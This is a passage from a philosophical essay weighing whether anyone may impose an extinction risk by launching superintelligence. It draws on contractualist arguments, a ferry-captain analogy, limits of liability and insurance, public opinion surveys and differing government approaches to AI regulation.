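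His objection is strong against policies that sacrifice a few unknown people for everyone else, but much weaker against the first launch. In that case everyone lives or everyone dies, so nobody is sacrificed to give another person a long life. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues more broadly that contractualist principles for avoiding harm either add people's losses together under another name or, if extended to ordinary risks, would forbid all action.

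Morgan-Knapp's *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* proposes a contractualist rule under which regulators should permit a beneficial but risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. This rules out the third launch. It might also rule out the first, if some people don't want what superintelligence offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern technology but lives under a flight path, where falling debris might kill him. One answer to Jeb is that he benefits from a society in which people are free to live as they like, even if this creates small risks for others. This answer is reasonable for a risk as small as falling debris, but not for a 10% chance of death.

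Comparing complaints by size gives a stranger result for the third launch. Each of the lucky 1% gains 1,220 expected years, while everyone else loses four. The strongest claim therefore belongs to one of the winners, and it favours launching. A contractualist could reply, as the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested in another context, that claims are stronger when they come from people who are worse off. She could also say that a claim not to be endangered is stronger than a claim to be given something extra. That second reply assumes that harming people is morally different from failing to help them, and the case for delay may depend on the same assumption.

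### The people who die while the world waits

The strongest reply to the argument from consent is that people who die during a delay didn't consent to it either. Neither launching nor waiting will ever have everyone's agreement. If a dying woman would gladly take a 10% risk for the chance of a cure, a government that makes her wait is also risking her life without her consent.

Contractualism can strengthen this reply. Suppose that waiting a year would cut the launch risk from 10% to 9%, and that success would save everyone still alive. For a healthy person with a 0.1% chance of dying that year, waiting would raise the chance of a long life from 90% to 90.9%. For a patient with a 50% chance of dying, it would lower that chance from 90% to 45.5%. The patient's complaint against waiting is almost 50 times as large as the healthy person's complaint against launching. If complaints can't be added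 together, the patient's complaint prevails however many healthy people there are. Yet at the actual death rate of 0.75% a year, waiting would save about 26 million more people on average than launching now. It's hard to believe that the sickest person alive should set the date for everyone, so the number of people affected must matter to some degree.

The reply also assumes that failing to develop a cure is morally like exposing people to a new danger. Under Scanlon's Rescue Principle, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when we could do so at a slight or moderate sacrifice. A company that withheld a safe cure for ageing would plainly violate this principle. But a 10% chance of killing everyone isn't a moderate sacrifice, and most of the lives at stake aren't the company's to sacrifice. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford argues that contractualism leads to a more demanding principle,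 which requires even great sacrifices to save others. Even that principle concerns what a rescuer must give up herself, and doesn't permit her to risk other people's lives.

Imagine a ferry captain with 100 passengers who sees 20 people drowning near some rocks. If he goes to help, there is a 10% chance that the ferry will sink and everyone will drown. Going in means about 12 deaths on average, and staying away means 20. Even so, he should ask his passengers first if there is time, though he doesn't need the swimmers' permission to stay away. If he goes in without asking and the ferry sinks, he has drowned 100 people who were safe, which seems morally different from failing to save 20, even though the deaths are equally real.

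The AI case is less clear than that of a ferry captain who risks his passengers' lives to save swimmers, because everyone will eventually die if nobody finds a cure. A ban would also go beyond declining to help, since it would stop others from trying. A government that kept a proven drug from dying patients would share responsibility for their deaths. But superintelligence hasn't been proven to save lives, and stopping someone from risking other people's lives in a rescue is different from killing the people he hoped to save.

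Anyone who delays superintelligence owes the dying a justification, such as evidence that the delay is making a launch much safer. But their complaint about delay doesn't give a private company the right to decide for everyone else. Human rights law also offers support to both sides. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, uses the right to life to argue that states have a duty to regulate AI's existential threat, but it also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best way to advance human rights, for example by helping to control outbreaks of disease.

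### What a company can lose

A company's financial stake in the bet is very different from the public's. Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion if it stops and would be worth $20 trillion after a successful launch. If it counts only its shareholders' money, it breaks even at a 90% risk of failure. The shareholders lose $2 trillion in a failed launch, whether the failure destroys only the company or all of humanity.

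The public's loss has no such cap. American agencies value a statistical life at $10 million, so 8.2 billion lives are worth $82 quadrillion. A 10% risk of extinction is then an expected loss of $8.2 quadrillion, or 4,100 times what the company is worth. Even at $1 million per life, the expected loss is 410 times the company's worth. The executives would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but their deaths would be a tiny part of the total loss.

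The law usually closes such a gap by making companies pay for the harm they do. But no company can pay more than it owns, and after extinction there would be no courts, plaintiffs or defendants. Insurance can't price the risk either. An insurer could sell unlimited cover against extinction for a dollar because it would never have to pay a claim, so a low premium wouldn't show that the system was safe. Liability is still useful against smaller disasters, and it could reduce the risk of extinction if the same precautions prevent both.

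Compensation also raises a problem for Frick's approach. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging a practice only by people's prospects beforehand can't explain why its victims should receive reasonable compensation. If the launch causes extinction, no victims will be left to pay, so compensation would have to come before the launch.

A government could, in principle, charge companies for the risk before they launch. At $10 million a life, a company worth $2 trillion could pay for an extinction risk of at most about one in 41,000. The charge would depend on the size of the risk, which nobody knows how to estimate reliably. Compensation also wouldn't amount to consent, because people who are paid for a danger they can't refuse haven't agreed to it.

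### What people say they want

The most direct evidence of what people want comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. In a separate result, 64% wanted developers either to hold back superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or never to build it. Only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible.

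A sample of 2,000 normally has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the wording is a bigger concern than the sample size. The institute campaigns for the kind of pause it asked about. "Until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to support when the question doesn't mention what people could lose by waiting. Respondents did hear about AI's benefits as well as its risks, but someone who agrees to a pause may not agree to give up a possible cure for their own illness. The survey is good evidence that most Americans don't want companies to race ahead, but it doesn't show much about how long they would be willing to wait.

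Other surveys are more mixed. Gallup (2026) found that 39% of Americans thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, but 52% thought it does equal amounts of both. In *Public Attitudes on AI*, by the University of Wisconsin research group SCIMEP, 59.4% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", but Americans' moral views were divided, with a slight preference for pursuing the benefits.

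Many people who expect AI to cause human extinction don't treat it as urgent. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in mid-2026, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but named other issues. The "don't care" in the title may be too harsh, because people can fear something they don't expect their vote to change.

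No sound survey appears to have asked what risk of extinction people would accept in return for the benefits of superintelligence. *Should we build ASI*, a web page, offers a 90% chance of a world without disease and a 10% chance that everyone dies, with a majority vote deciding for all. It reports no sample or results, and people who seek out such a page are unlikely to be typical. A useful survey would vary the risk, the benefit and the alternative. It would tell some respondents that refusing means never building superintelligence, and others that refusing means building it ten years later, because someone could sensibly accept a 10% risk in the first case and refuse it in the second.

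The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 proposes a prohibition that could be lifted only with both scientific consensus and public support. The surgeon likewise needs both a good prognosis and the patient's consent. But the phrase "strong public buy-in" leaves open how large a majority would be enough and which public would have to agree, and Americans are only about 4% of the people who would bear the risk.

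### What governments have decided

Governments often impose risks on unwilling minorities, for example when they build nuclear power stations or go to war. Elections give them some authority to do this, which AI companies don't have. This authority is weaker than individual consent and doesn't extend to foreigners, but it is the closest most risky projects get to permission.

In February 2026, governments were taking different approaches to AI. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) described China and the European Union as stricter and India as largely deregulatory. In the United States, the Trump administration favoured a market-led approach and had tried to remove most state-level rules. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing a ban on superintelligence, and Axios reported that he was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's dangers. His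 ban would directly address whether anyone may take the risk, but it was one senator's proposal and not a government decision.

A government can regulate AI strictly without deciding how much extinction risk a company may impose. Leaving this undecided is still a choice, because it lets companies go ahead at whatever risk they find acceptable. Russell is objecting to this kind of permission by default when he complains that governments are letting private companies gamble with everyone's lives.

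In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Americans most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide how advanced AI develops, with national government agencies a close second. An international body could represent more of the people at risk than any single government. But scientists have no special authority to say whether a 5% risk is worth a cure for ageing, so such a body would also need members accountable to the public for that decision.
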